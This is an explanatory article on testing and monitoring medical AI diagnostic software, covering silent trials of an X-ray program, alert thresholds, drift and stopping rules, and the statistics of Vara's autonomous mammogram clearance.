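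The hospital could discover this by testing the program on its own stored X-rays. It could then run the program silently, processing every new X-ray without showing radiologists the output. Silent running also reveals practical faults, such as images that never reach the program. Over three months, the hospital takes 8,000 X-rays, of which 160 show a collapsed lung. The program finds 122 of them, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 69% to 82%, entirely below the target. If the hospital had stopped after 30 collapsed lungs, with 23 found, the interval would have been about 59% to 88%, too wide to tell whether the program met the target.

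The radiologists' reports can serve as the reference answer, but radiologists also miss cases. A second radiologist should check the X-rays on which the program and the report disagree, and a random sample of those that both called normal. She needs to check the disagreements promptly, because if the silent program has found a collapsed lung that the first radiologist missed, the patient's doctor has to know.

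The hospital also has to choose a threshold. With a specificity of 90%, the program produces 784 false alarms in the three months, about nine a day. If the hospital lowers the threshold for portable machines until sensitivity there reaches 85%, and specificity falls to 70% on those machines, the total number of false alarms doubles to 1,568, about 17 a day. Radiologists who find nothing in that many cases flagged as urgent may soon stop hurrying to open them.

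The hospital would probably do better to use the program only on X-rays from fixed machines, where it finds 92% of cases. It would also have to make sure that flagged X-rays don't delay those from intensive care. Running the program silently can't show how radiologists will respond to its alerts, so the hospital should start with one department and measure how quickly patients get treatment.

### Noticing drift and deciding when to stop

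A program that works well in January may work badly in June because the hospital has bought a new machine, admitted different patients or installed an update. A change in the software's output is often the quickest warning. With the narrower use, the program would flag about 36 X-rays a week. If it flags 70 in the week after an engineer services a machine, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the hospital can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether the program is still finding the right patients, even if that number is stable.

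To measure that, the hospital has to keep comparing the program's results with confirmed diagnoses. It could decide in advance to switch the program off and investigate if the program misses 15 or more of the latest 100 collapsed lungs. At the usual miss rate of 8%, a set of 100 cases has only a 1.3% chance of triggering the rule. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the chance is 92%. But the fixed machines produce only about 80 cases in three months, so each set takes nearly four months to collect. The hospital should therefore also test the program again whenever it changes a machine or accepts an update, without waiting for new cases.

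A stopping rule needs a named person who can switch the software off without a committee meeting, and a plan for working once the software is off. For this program the plan is simple, because radiologists can go back to reading X-rays in their usual order. A hospital that has reduced its staff because of the software can't stop so easily, so it should keep some spare capacity or arrange help from another hospital.

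Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health systems keep lists of approved AI tools, check each one against local standards and follow its performance over time. A large hospital can do this, but a clinic that sees five collapsed lungs a year has too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity. Small clinics need to pool their results with others that use the same machines, or get results for each machine type from the developer.

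### Letting software decide only some cases

The hospital in the example decides when to use the software based on machine type. Developers can also use the software's own score, so that the software decides cases with very low or very high scores and clinicians decide the rest. The software's accuracy on the cases it decides then matters more than its average accuracy.

An early example was CoDoC, which researchers at Google described in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC learns from the diagnostic program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases, without looking at the images. For each range of scores, it works out whether the program or the clinician has been more reliable and assigns new cases accordingly. On stored British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by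 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' work by 66%.

This was a calculation from old readings rather than a trial. Clinicians who receive only the difficult cases may read them more carefully or with more fatigue. The best ranges can also change with a new scanner or a new version of the program. A hospital that uses this method therefore has to monitor the rule that assigns cases as well as the program that reads them.

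Vara, the German company whose software radiologists used in the PRAIM study, has long sorted mammograms in a similar way. The company's own 2025 description, on Grand Challenge's *Vara* page, lists three groups: confidently normal, highly suspicious, and unclassified. At that time, the software drafted reports for the mammograms in the normal group, and a radiologist still read those mammograms.

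### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 Vara announced the first CE-certified software that may report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The press release, published by the investor VI Partners as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), says the certification is in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. Screening programmes can use the software only as national guidelines allow, and Vara doesn't expect them to start immediately.

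Both accounts come from the company. They don't name the notified body that issued the certificate or give the share of mammograms the software clears and how many cancers it misses among them. Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for certification. But radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram, including those the software had marked as normal, and the study had no results yet for interval cancers. PRAIM can show how many cancers radiologists found among the "normal" mammograms, but not what happens when no radiologist reads them.

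Whether this use is acceptable depends on a miss rate so small that it is easy to misjudge. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, two radiologists would find cancer in 600 of them, and the software clears 60,000. The table includes only the cancers the radiologists would have found.

| Cancers per 10,000 cleared women | Share of cleared women without such a cancer | Cancers lost | Share of the 600 |
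|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 6 | 1% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 30 | 5% |
| 10 | 99.90% | 60 | 10% |

A company could truthfully say that 99.9% of the women its software cleared had no cancer that radiologists would have found, even if the programme missed a tenth of the cancers it would otherwise have detected. The percentage is high because few women at screening have cancer. In this example, 99.4% of all the women screened have no cancer that radiologists would find.

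Better detection elsewhere could make up for the loss. If the software also warns radiologists about suspicious mammograms and helps them find 60 more cancers, a programme that misses 30 in the cleared mammograms still finds 30 more overall. But the programme could keep the warnings and have radiologists read the cleared mammograms too, and then it would gain all 60. Koopman and Widen's objection to risk subsidies in cars also applies here.

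Saving radiologists' time is a better argument. Leaving 60,000 mammograms unread saves 120,000 readings, enough for two radiologists to read each mammogram from another 60,000 women and find about 360 cancers at the same rate. A country where women wait months for screening could reasonably accept missing 30 cancers to find 360. If every woman is already screened on time, leaving mammograms unread would only save money or give radiologists time for other work, and missing 30 cancers would be much harder to justify.

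To guard against drift, Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks each site's equipment, the share of women called back and the number of cancers found, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. Vara says this provides the human oversight that the AI Act will require. ATMON should catch a sudden fault, such as a new mammography machine whose images the software misreads, but it is unlikely to catch a small rise in missed cancers at one site. A site that screens 20,000 women a year would find about 120 cancers, and chance can move that number by about 20 either way, so a 5% loss, or six cancers a year, would be too small to detect.

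Checking a random sample of cleared mammograms doesn't solve this either. At a rate of five cancers per 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. By the 3/n rule, a programme would need to check 30,000 cleared mammograms and find no cancer to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Screening programmes therefore have to pool results across many sites. Vara's software is used in more than 250,000 screenings a month, so Vara and its customers have enough cases for such a check.

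A programme could start by having one radiologist still read each mammogram the software clears, without knowing it has been cleared. Among 60,000 cleared mammograms, radiologists would find about six cancers at the lowest rate in the table and about 30 at the middle rate, a difference that chance would rarely hide. The count would be slightly low, because one reader misses some cancers that two would find. The programme would also have to follow the women for two years and count their interval cancers, but it would have a good estimate of the miss rate before any mammogram went unread by a radiologist.
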